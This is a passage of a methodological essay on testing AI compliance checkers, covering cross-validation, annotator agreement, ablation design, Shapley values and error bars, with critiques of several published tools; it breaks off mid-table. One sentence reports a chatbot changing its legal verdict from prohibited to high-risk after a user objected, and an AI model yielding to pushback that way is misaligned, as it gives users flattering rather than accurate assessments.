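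A design that takes less computation uses three folds for fitting, one for choosing settings and one for testing. *Attention-Graph Curvature* does this for its neural networks, but chooses the decision threshold on the same data it uses for fitting. That may produce a poor threshold, but it doesn't inflate the test score, because any harm from a poor threshold shows up in that score.

Goehausen and Sousa set aside 15% of each training set to choose a threshold. The five folds produced thresholds from 0.20 to 0.65, which is a wide range on a scale from 0 to 1, although they describe it as tight clustering. The range hardly mattered here because the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 98.48% and 98.68%. For their headline result, they instead chose a single operating point using the held-out predictions. With 12,111 samples and few settings to choose, this probably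 added little to the score, but the same shortcut on 41 samples could add a lot.

### Why five fold scores are not five measurements

In a five-fold test, any two training sets share three of their four folds, so one unusual organisation affects four of the five versions of the tool. A tester who treats the five scores as independent will usually report too narrow an interval. For this reason, *Attention-Graph Curvature* repeats its five-fold test with ten random partitions and calculates the spread over the ten repetitions, not the 50 folds.

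That spread shows only how much the result depends on the partition, because the bank has the same 20 systems however many times it repeats the test. To estimate how much the result would vary with other systems, it can use bootstrapping again, drawing whole systems instead of single answers. *GRADE* resamples whole tasks in this way 2,000 times. It gives no interval for a collection in which only five of 35 tasks had a successful attempt, because resampling can't make up for having so few such tasks.

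### What tests of governance tools have held out

*RATION* holds out requests within each field of work, so its results support claims about new requests from the same fields. *A Multi-solution Study on GDPR AI-enabled Completeness Checking of DPAs* (2023) tests programs that check data-processing contracts against the EU's privacy law. It uses a single split instead of cross-validation, with 70% of 169 contracts for development and 30% for testing. It splits whole contracts rather than their 31,185 sentences, so the result applies to new contracts. However, two contracts based on the same law firm's template could still fall on opposite sides of the split.

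*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) calculates an AI agent's readiness score from 25 conversational turns with one set of traps, then tests whether the score predicts failure on ten turns with a different set. The same software supplies both sets, so a successful test would show that the score predicts failure on similar traps, but not necessarily in ordinary use.

Sadhu and colleagues show how much a test result can change with the unit held out. Their detector uses a language model's internal activity to classify whether a text describes a violation. They tested it on 11 collections of compliance and safety cases.

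| What the test held out | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cases from a collection used for calibration | 0.849 |
| A whole collection | 0.728 |
| All the compliance collections, or all the safety collections | 0.55 and 0.48 |

The detector therefore transfers to new collections of a familiar kind, but not between safety and compliance. A model that only counts words also averaged 0.728 on new collections, so using the internal activity gave no overall advantage there.

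Word counts can also expose weak test cases. On four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a word-counting model scored so well without seeing the rule that the benchmark couldn't show whether a detector applies it. One of these was *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which uses documentation for fictional AI systems. Splitting the data can't fix this, because the telltale words appear in every fold.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 templates, each combining two rules with two scenarios. Each scenario breaks one rule and satisfies the other, so neither the rule nor the scenario alone reveals the answer. With all four combinations in the same fold, word counts scored exactly 0.500, and the detector scored only 0.50 to 0.54.

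### ComplianceAtlas: 37 gaps from nine systems

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads answers to compliance questionnaires and finds gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act. It has a built-in taxonomy of 20 types of gap, such as "no monitoring in production" or "logs not kept long enough". The tool first applies rules that look for key phrases indicating a gap or ruling one out. If no rule applies and the answer is ambiguous, a language model chooses a type from the taxonomy. A final step removes gaps that other answers contradict.

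The test set has 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems, with 37 known gaps. The published scores correspond to 32 gaps found, five missed and eight false alarms:

recall = 32 ÷ (32 + 5) = 0.865

precision = 32 ÷ (32 + 8) = 0.800

GPT-4o, given descriptions of the gap types and a few worked examples, found 24 of the gaps and produced 29 false alarms. The large difference from the tool's results on the same items supports the claim that the tool's structure helps on this material.

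How well the tool would do elsewhere is much less certain. If the 37 gaps were independent, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 72% to 94%, and for precision from about 65% to 90%. But 15 of the 41 items describe a single system, and an item shares its system with 6.6 others on average. If results within a system have a correlation of 0.2 (an assumption for illustration), the 37 gaps carry roughly as much information as

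37 ÷ (1 + 6.6 × 0.2) ≈ 16

independent ones, and the interval for recall widens to about 63% to 96%. Most of the gap types concerning human oversight appear only in the 15-item system. So do the gaps in log retention, on which the tool scored perfectly.

Driouich and colleagues report no cross-validation. Holding out one system at a time would mean writing the key phrases, prompts and settings using eight systems, testing on the ninth, and repeating this for all nine. This would show whether the tool recognises gaps in answers whose wording its developers hadn't seen. With the largest system held out, only 26 items would remain for development and several gap types would have no examples, which would realistically test how the tool handles a new customer. Most systems have only three items, so their individual scores would be rough. The average of the nine scores would still be a useful second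 figure, because the largest system would no longer contribute over a third of the result.

Splitting the data fairly after the rules are written is hard, because the people who wrote them can't forget the answers they have read. Driouich and colleagues checked their taxonomy against questionnaires from six families of AI system. The test set also covers six families, but they don't say whether the questionnaires were the same. They also explain that the tool missed one gap because its phrase list lacked "offline only", and that adding the phrase would fix the error. They are right, but the item would then be development data. It would be cleaner to freeze the tool and test it on new questionnaires, preferably from another organisation.

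### When the labels are wrong

Cross-validation compares the tool's verdicts with the experts' labels, so it can't detect wrong labels. If the experts consistently mistake an acceptable monitoring process for a gap, the mistake will appear in every fold, and a tool that learns it will score higher than one that applies the law correctly.

In *ComplianceAtlas*, a compliance specialist and an AI engineer labelled the items by following the definitions in the tool's own taxonomy. The score therefore measures how closely the tool's use of the taxonomy matches theirs. If the taxonomy omits an obligation, neither the tool nor the answer key will contain it. Driouich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally compute agreement between the annotators "at scale" and that the borderline types need larger studies.

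Raw agreement can be misleading when most items are clean. Suppose two reviewers each find ten gaps in the same 100 answers.

| | Reviewer B: gap | Reviewer B: no gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: gap** | 5 | 5 |
| **Reviewer A: no gap** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90% of the answers. But if each had picked ten at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average (both reporting a gap in 1% and neither in 81%). Cohen's kappa, a common chance-corrected measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

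κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. At least one reviewer found a gap in 15 answers, but both found one in only five of those, which the 90% agreement rate doesn't reflect.

Kappa also has to be calculated from enough cases. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 because its author and one other annotator agreed on the class of all 20 incidents, but that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of 86%. The paper also discloses that the other annotator wrote a work it cites. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for leaks of private data by AI agents, used two independent experts in each of four fields, who reached kappas of 0.75 to 0.82. It used 200 labelled segments to set its automated judge's threshold and a separate 240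 to check agreement between judges.

When annotators often disagree, it is hard to tell a tool's errors from differences of opinion between annotators. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled 300 records of AI incidents by how organisations had responded, without seeing each other's labels or those of a language model. The model gave exactly the same set of labels as one annotator for 48% of records and as the other for 55%. It agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other, so the records on which it differed from them can't all be counted as its mistakes.

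High agreement isn't enough either, since two people who follow the same flawed definition will agree. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a governance framework for transport systems, separates three levels of evidence: whether its catalogue of obligations and controls is consistent, whether it still works in different scenarios, and whether independent experts confirm it. The framework has passed only the first two, and the paper stresses that consistency doesn't show what experts would conclude.

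Outside experts have checked some compliance tools. *PASTA* (2026), which compares an AI system's documentation with several policies, recruited three legal experts to rate the same material. The rank correlation between its ratings and theirs was 0.761 for whether a policy was relevant and 0.626 for how serious a violation was. For *TESSA* (2026), a chatbot that guides small companies through the AI Act, one lawyer reviewed the assessments of its answers to 100 scenarios. A review by one lawyer adds legal expertise but can't show how often another lawyer would disagree.

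### Twelve public checkers without an answer key

In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) selected 12 public tools from an initial 45. Eight use questionnaires, two are chatbots and two analyse technical material. The researchers checked which of 18 articles of the Act each tool covers.

| Subject | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
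|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk | 10 |
| Transparency to users and the public | 9 |
| Data governance | 5 |
| Human oversight | 5 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | 3 |

The tools mostly help users find their system's risk category, and fewer address what that category requires. Tao and colleagues note that a missing article isn't always a fault, because some tools are meant only to classify risk. But a company that treats such a tool's report as a full assessment could overlook most of its duties.

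Tao and colleagues also ran six scenarios, from a spam filter to emotion recognition at work, through the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may". Some of this caution is justified, because how the law applies depends on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports often didn't identify the missing fact.

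The study doesn't give an accuracy rate for the checkers. It deliberately doesn't set a definitive legal answer for every output, since the answer can depend on details and exceptions. Two annotators coded the tools and settled their differences by discussion, without calculating an agreement statistic. The study treats the task as too small to need one, but some categories required judgment, such as how transparent a tool is about its reasoning.

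Contradictory verdicts can reveal errors even without an answer key. Given the same prompt, the chatbot EU AI Act Insight GPT classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its verdict from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. At least one verdict in each pair must be wrong. The bank could run this test on any checker by entering the same facts several times in different words.

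### Consistent judges that are wrong

Repeated runs measure a tool's reliability (whether its verdicts are consistent) but can't establish its validity (whether they are correct). *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) measures both for language models that judge whether a chatbot's responses comply with rules on, for example, privacy and transparency. Dussert observes that a judge that marks every response as compliant is perfectly reliable but entirely invalid.

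Dussert wrote an answer key for 49 cases, each with four yes-or-no questions, and ran four small models on the cases with the questions in three different orders. A separate consistency measure, calculated on a larger set of responses, was how often a judge's written reason supported its own score.

| Judge | Reason supports the score | Agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 91.6% | 69.1% |
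| gemma3:4b | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 92.6% | 60.2% |
| mistral:7b | 92.7% | 51.5% |

The most consistent judge, mistral:7b, was also the least valid, performing barely better than chance. Its agreement on each criterion was identical in all three question orders, as would happen if it gave the same answers regardless of the text. Other judges were sensitive to the order. Agreement for phi4-mini on privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when the same four questions were reordered.

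These figures are rough. Each criterion has only nine or ten cases, so a score for one criterion has a margin of error of about 15 points if the four questions in a case are independent, and about 30 if they aren't. Comparisons between orders are more precise because they use the same cases. The answer key draws on official guidance, but experts haven't validated it yet, so a judge that disagrees with it isn't always wrong.

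Dussert also assigned each criterion to the judge with the highest agreement on it. This panel scored 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single judge. But Dussert chose the judges and scored the panel on the same cases, which guarantees that the panel does at least as well as any single judge. Nearly all of the 3.5-point gain comes from transparency, where the panel replaced phi4-mini with qwen3:1.7b based on ten cases. A fairer test would leave out one case at a time, in all three orders, and use the remaining cases to choose the judge for each criterion. It would then score only the chosen judges' answers to the case left out.

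## Designing an ablation

A compliance tool usually has several parts, such as the phrase rules, language model and final filter in *ComplianceAtlas*. A score for the whole tool doesn't show what each part contributes. To find out, testers run an ablation, in which they remove or replace a part, rerun the same test and compare the results.

An ablation measures how a system's result on one particular test changes when the tester removes a part in a particular way. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that this doesn't show that the part would help on another benchmark, or that the parts work independently.

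An easy test can also make a useful part look worthless. *AURA* (2026), which describes an AI assistant, reports an ablation on routine actions such as sleeping at home at 6 a.m. These actions pass any reasonable check, and the differences between versions were smaller than the noise in the judge's scores (about 0.03). But on factual questions, the full system scored 0.64 and a version without its additions scored 0.07.

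### Remove, replace or retune

| What the tester does | Example | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the part | Switch off the language model and change nothing else | What the present tool loses if the part fails |
| Replaces it with a simple substitute | Use a keyword search instead of the language model | Whether the more complex part is worth having |
| Removes it and retunes the rest | Switch off the language model, then adjust the phrase rules and thresholds | How good a tool the bank could build without the part |

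Suppose the full tool catches 90 of 100 violations. It might catch 60 with the language model off, 75 after the remaining parts are retuned, and 82 with a keyword search in the model's place. The bank needs the first figure to estimate how many more violations it would miss during an outage, and the other two to decide whether to pay for the language model. Retuning requires separate development data, and the full tool should get the same amount of tuning, or the comparison will favour the smaller tool.

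Krishnamachari considers replacing a part with a simpler counterpart the most rigorous design when a natural one exists. This works well for justifying the part's complexity, but a good substitute hides how much the system depends on having some part in that place.

Score drops are hard to compare when one ablation replaces a component and another removes one. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) describes a system that helps an AI agent learn from past tasks. The full system scored 83.09. Replacing its update procedure with a generic one lowered the score to 73.38, while switching off its memory lowered it to 77.34. The paper reports the first drop as the largest. But a poor substitute can do harm, for instance by storing useless lessons, so removing the update procedure altogether might have lowered the score less.

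### The choice of replacement

Testers can't simply switch off a part if a later step needs its output. Suppose the tool averages a score from its phrase rules and a score from its language model, both between 0 and 1, and reports a gap if the average is above 0.5. If the tester replaces the language model's score with 0, the average can never exceed 0.5, so the tool reports no gaps and the language model looks indispensable. If the tester uses 0.5 instead, the tool reports a gap whenever the rules score above 0.5, so the result shows what the rules can do alone.

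Removing a feature to test an explanation can mislead the model as well as deprive it of information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates these two effects for replacing a component's value inside a neural network. Deletion removes the information the component provided. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that the rest of the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average.

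No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower expected loss than the best constant. If a tester draws replacement values at random, the expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, replacing its value with the best constant caused only 11.1% as much loss as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as using its value on another random input, and 33.0% as much as using its average value. Most of the importance that the other three methods assigned to a typical component therefore came from the replacement value.

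Even the best constant may mislead the network a little, so it may not remove spoofing entirely. The tester should choose the constant on development cases, because choosing it on the test cases would make the measured loss too small. The method holds the rest of the network fixed, so it doesn't show how well a retrained network would do without the component.

### Overlapping and interdependent parts

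Suppose the bank tests two tools, each with two checkers, on 100 known violations. In the first tool, the checkers look for the same violations by different methods. In the second, checker A finds the relevant passage and checker B judges it, so neither is useful alone.

| Active checkers | Violations caught by the first tool | Violations caught by the second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
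| A only | 80 | 0 |
| B only | 80 | 0 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

Removing either checker from the first tool makes it miss 10 more violations, but removing both makes it miss 90 more. A bank that removed one at a time might decide that neither matters much and drop both. Removing either checker from the second tool makes it miss 90 more, so the two losses add up to 180, twice what the tool catches.

Adding parts one at a time has a similar weakness. In the first tool, whichever checker the tester adds first gains 80 violations, and the other gains 10. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark of research work for language models, includes a task with a made-up table of this kind. Accuracy starts at 61.2 and rises to 66.2 with module A, 67.2 with A and B, and 67.7 with all three modules. The table doesn't establish the task's intended conclusion that A provides the largest gain, because B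 might have gained just as much if it had been added first.

The Shapley value, which SHAP uses for features, deals with the order by averaging over all of them. For part i,

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier parts and i) − v(earlier parts)]

where v is the number of violations that a set of parts catches. With two checkers there are two orders:

first tool: φ = (80 + 10) ÷ 2 = 45 for each checker

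second tool: φ = (0 + 90) ÷ 2 = 45 for each checker

The values add up to 90 in both tools, so they share out the credit completely. But they are identical for a tool that would barely notice the loss of a checker and one that would stop working. A separate calculation, the interaction, distinguishes them:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

It is −70 for the first tool, where the checkers duplicate each other's work, and +90 for the second, where they depend on each other.

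*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses Shapley values to credit the modules of AI agents, such as planning and reflection. It reports that combining modules with high values consistently led to predictable gains. This can't be a general rule, because the second checker in the first tool has a value of 45 but adds only 10.

### Testing every combination

Testing every combination of parts shows directly which parts overlap or depend on each other, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 32 for five parts and 1,024 for ten. Removing one part at a time takes only n + 1 versions, or 11 for ten parts. Removing every pair as well brings the total to 56 and would expose two overlapping checkers. It would miss three interchangeable checkers, because removing any two leaves one that still works.

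Sometimes filling in the full table of combinations takes almost no extra work. If the checkers work independently and the tool reports whatever either one flags, the bank can run each checker once and work out the result of every combination from the stored verdicts. This doesn't work when one part of the tool changes another part's input.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five parts of a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On 100 school mathematics problems, a small Llama model solved 24% with all five parts and 42% without planning. Planning had a negative Shapley value on these problems and on questions that required searching for facts.

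On the search questions, a model that adds up the effects of the parts explained 92% of the variation between combinations. Liu concludes that developers can assess each part independently. But based on the published scores, tool use alone explains about 86%, so the good fit is weak evidence of how the other four combine. The tool-use part also contained the instructions for submitting an answer, so taking it out removed both the tools and those instructions.

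The same table contains reversals. In a single run, adding structured reasoning lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217 with tools alone, but raised it from 0.212 to 0.271 with tools and reflection. Averaged over ten runs, the score fell from 0.233 to 0.215 with tools alone and rose from 0.193 to 0.220 with tools and reflection, so the difference between the two effects shrank to about a third. A full table contains many such contrasts, and a tester who picks out the most striking ones will partly be picking out noise. Liu also wrote the instructions for each part separately, and acknowledges that tuning them together might reduce the interference.

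Testing only some of the combinations can be a good compromise. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four additions to an agent that writes input files for a physics simulator. It used eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that the average effect of each addition could be separated from interactions between pairs. Retrieval, which searches the simulator's documentation, lowered the average score by 0.037. However, this design can't distinguish an interaction between two of the additions from one between the other two. Two of the additions also used the same validator, so when one was removed, the other could still perform much of the same function.

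### Telling a drop from noise

Removing one checker from the bank's first tool lowers detection from 90% to 80%. If the bank treats these as results from two separate samples of 100, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 5.0 points

and the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points. But both versions faced the same violations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference case by case:

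standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n

Ten violations go from caught to missed and 90 stay the same, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points and an interval from 4.1 to 15.9 points. In other systems, removing a part can also turn misses into catches. If 15 violations go from caught to missed and 5 go from missed to caught, the net loss is still 10, but the interval widens to 1.4 to 18.6 points. Testers should therefore report both the new misses and the new catches.

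These formulas work best with large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that, in simulations with 100 cases, intervals meant to contain the true value of a single score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 10 losses in 100 cases and no gains, that interval runs from 5.5 to 17.4 points. If the violations come from only a few AI systems, the bank should resample whole systems instead, as in cross-validation.

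Language models add a second source of noise because they can give different answers to the same case. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of an unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some of this variation remained at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness.

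With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, two single runs of an identical system will differ by more than three points about 16% of the time. If the tester averages five runs of each version, the averages will differ by that much only about 0.2% of the time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing configurations of an agent reliably took about five runs of each. But repeated runs use the same cases, so they can't show how the tool would perform on other violations.

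An ablation also needs a rule for scoring failed runs, because the choice can reverse a result. In 42% of the configurations that Wiedmann and colleagues tested, the agent finished the task in some runs and not in others. They averaged scores over finished runs only, whereas Ho and colleagues scored a failure as zero. Giving agents with smaller language models more time let more of them finish but lowered the average score of those that did. That can happen simply because the average now includes weak attempts that would otherwise not have finished, although Wiedmann and colleagues found largely the same pattern in configurations that finished under every time limit.

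Comparing the system with itself is a useful check on the whole procedure, since any difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. The test comes from Kaplan's Calibrated Instrument (2026), an earlier method that also used positive controls, which are changes with a known effect.

A statistically insignificant drop doesn't show that a part is unnecessary, because the test may have been too small to detect a real loss. The bank should decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, and check that the whole confidence interval is below that limit. Even if removing a part loses none of the 100 violations, the true loss could be up to 3%. Showing that it is below 2% would take 149 violations with none lost.

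### Several parts and several outcomes

Testing five parts on three outcomes makes 15 comparisons. If no part had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The tests in an ablation usually share data, which lowers this chance but still leaves it too high. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same questions. Comparing every pair produced at least one false difference 19% of the time, while a single overall test for any difference gave a false positive about 5% of the time.

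The paper recommends running the overall test first and then comparing pairs with a correction. Holm's correction compares the smallest of 15 p-values with 0.05 ÷ 15, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

An ablation can show that every component matters without showing which matters most. *YouRA* (2026) removed four components of an automated research system, one at a time, and compared the results on the same 30 combinations of task and language model. The average score fell by 1.13, 0.87, 1.13 and 1.12 points, and every drop remained significant after Holm's correction. None of the differences between the drops was significant, so the paper doesn't rank the components. It also didn't remove two components at once, so the results don't show whether they overlap or depend on each other.

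Measuring only detection can be misleading about how useful a part is. Suppose the bank adds 400 clean answers to its test of the first tool.

| Active checkers | Violations caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 400 | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 80 | 20 | $2 |
| B only | 80 | 60 | $30 |
| Both | 90 | 76 | $32 |

Checkers A and B have equal Shapley values for detection. But adding B to A to catch 10 more violations also produces 56 more false alarms, multiplies the cost by 16, and lowers the share of correct flags from 80% to 54%. The bank might still want B if a missed violation is expensive.

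### A protocol for the bank's tool

Suppose the bank's tool has three parts: phrase rules, a language model and a final filter. Before the first run, the bank should write down the following:

1. The version of the tool, and exactly what each part includes. A language model's plan in *AbGen* (2025), a benchmark for designing ablations, removed a component called "MPL" without establishing what the letters stood for, so nobody could have reproduced it.
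2. What happens to each part. *AblationBench* (2025), another such benchmark, asks for the action (remove, replace or add) and any replacement. The bank should also state whether it will retune the rest, and on which data.
3. The combinations. Three parts have eight, so the bank can run them all.
4. The cases: 100 known violations and 400 clean answers that nobody used to develop the tool, with a record of which AI system each describes.
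5. Five runs of each combination, 40 in all, plus five more of the full tool as a null test. A crash counts as a missed violation, or as no flag on a clean answer, and the bank reports the number of crashes.
6. One main outcome, the share of violations caught, with false alarms and cost reported beside it.
7. The analysis: average the runs for each case, take paired differences, calculate intervals by resampling whole systems, and apply Holm's correction to the planned comparisons.
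8. The decision rule. For example, the bank will drop the language model only if the whole interval for the loss in detection is below five points.
9. A commitment to publish every combination it runs. One task in *Act As a Real Researcher* is to search 150 experiment logs for missing ablation results and judge whether someone left them out selectively. A list written in advance makes that check easy.

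## Why ablation results on compliance tools are hard to interpret

A bank choosing a compliance tool often has to rely on an ablation that somebody else designed. Published tables show how much the score drops when each part is removed, but the drop may reflect the scoring formula, the test material or the people who wrote the answer key as much as the part itself. Three published examples show these problems: a framework for checking software tests, a benchmark for the EU AI Act, and a system that screens images.

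### A score that includes the part being tested

Bajaj and Khetan designed their framework to check software tests written by AI models before a company runs them. Such a test script might be insecure, or might not run at all. Five modules score each script, and the framework combines their results:

score = 0.29 × validation + 0.25 × security + 0.18 × explainability + 0.16 × compliance + 0.12 × audit − α × risk

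Here α sets how heavily the estimated risk counts. The framework rejects scripts with low scores or sends them to an expert. Bajaj and Khetan removed modules one at a time and reported these changes:

| Module removed | Weight in the score | Fall in reliability | Rise in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.25 | 14.4% | 23.1% |
| Compliance | 0.16 | 10.6% | 18.2% |
| Explainability | 0.18 | 8.7% | 12.9% |
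| Audit | 0.12 | 6.5% | 9.8% |

Deleting a module without changing the weights has the same effect as setting its score to zero. This kind of replacement also made the bank's language model look indispensable. Suppose the framework accepts scripts that score at least 0.80, and the risk term is zero. Suppose also that a sound script gets 0.9 from every module, while an insecure one gets 0.1 for security and 0.9 for everything else.

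| | All five modules | Security removed, other weights unchanged | Security removed, other weights rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound script | 0.90, accepted | 0.675, rejected | 0.90, accepted |
| Insecure script | 0.70, rejected | 0.675, rejected | 0.90, accepted |

If the weights are left unchanged after an ablation, the framework starts rejecting a good script. Rescaling the weights shows the real loss, which is that the framework accepts the insecure script.

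Whether this affected the published results depends on how Bajaj and Khetan measured reliability. They define it as the share of scripts in a set called A_v, which they don't define. If A_v contains the scripts that the framework accepts, the ablation is circular. If it contains the scripts that work when run, the score affects reliability only by deciding which scripts get through. Reliability probably depends on the score to some extent, because Bajaj and Khetan choose the weights to maximise a combination of measures that includes reliability, and the weights could affect reliability only through the score.

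A fair reply is that reliability can't simply be the weighted sum, because explainability has a larger weight than compliance, yet removing it lowers reliability less. The full framework also improved results that don't depend on a governance score. For example, the share of scripts that ran successfully rose from 84.7% without governance to 96.2% with it. But the ablation table doesn't include that measure. One of the two datasets, Defects4J, contains real software bugs and their fixes. A tester could check whether each generated script fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one, and repeat this after removing each module. The risk column needs a similar outside check, because the framework itself estimates the risk.

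### Worse than no governance

The full framework's reliability is 96.5%. Subtracting 14.4 points for the security module leaves 82.1%. Reliability without any governance was 83.5% in one table and 84.2% in another, so on this reading a framework with four working modules is less reliable than no framework.

Dependence between modules can't explain this by itself. If two checkers are useless without each other, removing one makes the tool only as bad as removing both. For the score to fall further, the remaining modules must do harm, for instance by rejecting good scripts, or the removal must have distorted the score, as in the example above. The four losses add up to 40.2 points, about three times the 13 points the whole framework adds.

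A more favourable reading is that the percentages are shares of the 13-point gain. Removing security would then lower reliability by only 1.9 points, and the four modules together would account for about 40% of the gain, which leaves plenty for validation. This reading would remove the contradiction but make the effects much smaller. Bajaj and Khetan could settle the question by publishing the reliability of each reduced version instead of the fall in reliability.

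Redundancy distorts results in the other direction. Voroshilov (2026) reports in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* that any one of several safeguards was enough to stop an AI agent from sending unlawful emails, although the study did not test every safeguard alone.

### The missing row

Bajaj and Khetan conclude that validation and security are the two most important modules for reliability. They say they removed each component individually, but their table has no row for validation, so the evidence for validation's importance is missing.

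There may be a good reason for not testing a version without the validation module. The module checks whether a script is correct and can run, so removing it might have left too little usable output to measure. Validation also has the largest weight in the score, but that doesn't mean removing it would have the largest effect, since the order of explainability and compliance by weight is reversed when they are ranked by measured effect. If removing validation had caused a drop of less than 10.6%, it would have ranked below compliance.

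*Act As a Real Researcher* calls missing configurations that all happen to favour the authors' claims an immediate red flag for reviewers. One missing row is weak evidence of selective reporting, and nobody outside the project knows what the result would have been. If the run failed, including the row and marking it as failed would have prevented the doubt.

### Figures that may not mean what their labels suggest

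Bajaj and Khetan give three 95% confidence intervals for the full framework, and each extends exactly one standard deviation either side of the mean. For reliability, the mean is 96.5%, the standard deviation is 1.3 points and the interval is 95.2% to 97.8%. If the standard deviation describes the spread of individual runs, about 68% of runs would fall within such a range, not 95%.

That doesn't prove that the intervals are wrong, because a confidence interval for an average gets narrower with more runs. With four runs, the usual large-sample formula gives a half-width of

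1.96 ÷ √4 = 0.98 standard deviations

which would round to the published figures. However, four runs are too few for that formula. The correct multiplier is 3.18, and the interval would be about 94.4% to 98.6%. With six runs and the correct multiplier, the half-width would be 1.05 standard deviations, so the published intervals could be roughly right. Bajaj and Khetan say that they repeated the experiments but not how many times.

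The ablation table has no intervals. If every version varies as much as the full framework, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Falls of 6.5 to 14.4 points would then be too large to be noise, but the 1.9-point gap between compliance and explainability could be noise, so the order of those two modules is uncertain. If the falls are instead shares of the gain, even the effect of removing security might be noise.

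Accuracy always lies between recall and specificity when all three are calculated from the same verdicts. For the full framework, recall is 94.9% and specificity is 96.9%, but the reported accuracy is 94.3%. For testing without governance, recall is 79.8% and specificity is 85.7%, but the accuracy is 72.8%. Bajaj and Khetan label the recall "validation" and the accuracy "governance", so the numbers may describe different sets of verdicts, in which case a reader can't combine them.

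### Experts who disagree

*AIReg-Bench* measures how closely language models reproduce experts' judgements of compliance with the AI Act. Its researchers had a small language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. The excerpts cover eight uses, including credit scoring, and five articles of the Act. The researchers told the model to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to include a subtle violation in the rest, but they didn't use those instructions as the answer key.

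Three law graduates, two qualified lawyers and a law student produced the answer key. They attended a training session and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt. Three of the six rated each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high), and the median rating became the label.

The annotators' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure for several raters that corrects for chance. The researchers call this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. Two annotators account for much of the disagreement, one with an average bias of −0.917 points and the other with +0.600. Excluding them would raise alpha to 0.786, but the researchers kept them to avoid choosing the data after seeing the results. This was sound, since a strict reader of a new law isn't necessarily wrong. The worst disagreement concerned risk management in a credit-scoring system,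 which received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A model that also rated it 1 would be four points from the label.

These differences between annotators are large compared with the effects an ablation on this benchmark has to measure. GPT-4o rated excerpts 0.458 points too high on average. It might not look too generous when compared with the most lenient annotator alone, but it would look far worse when compared with the strictest. A tester can find out how much this matters by repeating the comparison with each annotator left out in turn. If the same version scores best every time, the disagreement between experts doesn't affect the conclusion. The tester should also report the result separately for excerpts on which all three experts nearly agreed.

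Labels can be open to dispute even when the policy is written down. In *CompAgent*, Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) tested an image-screening system on a photograph of a sign for a racially segregated waiting room. The answer key marks the photograph as unsafe, but the system called it safe, citing the policy's exception for educational content about historical discrimination. An ablation that made the system ignore this exception would have improved its score on that image.

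### One change and two verdicts

The *AIReg-Bench* team ran a small ablation on GPT-4o. The standard prompt asks for scores that are "rigorous but fair". The team tried removing this instruction, replacing it with a request for critical and harsh scores, and withholding the text of the law. The table below includes two quantities that follow from the published averages:

average over-rating = (points too high − points too low) ÷ 120

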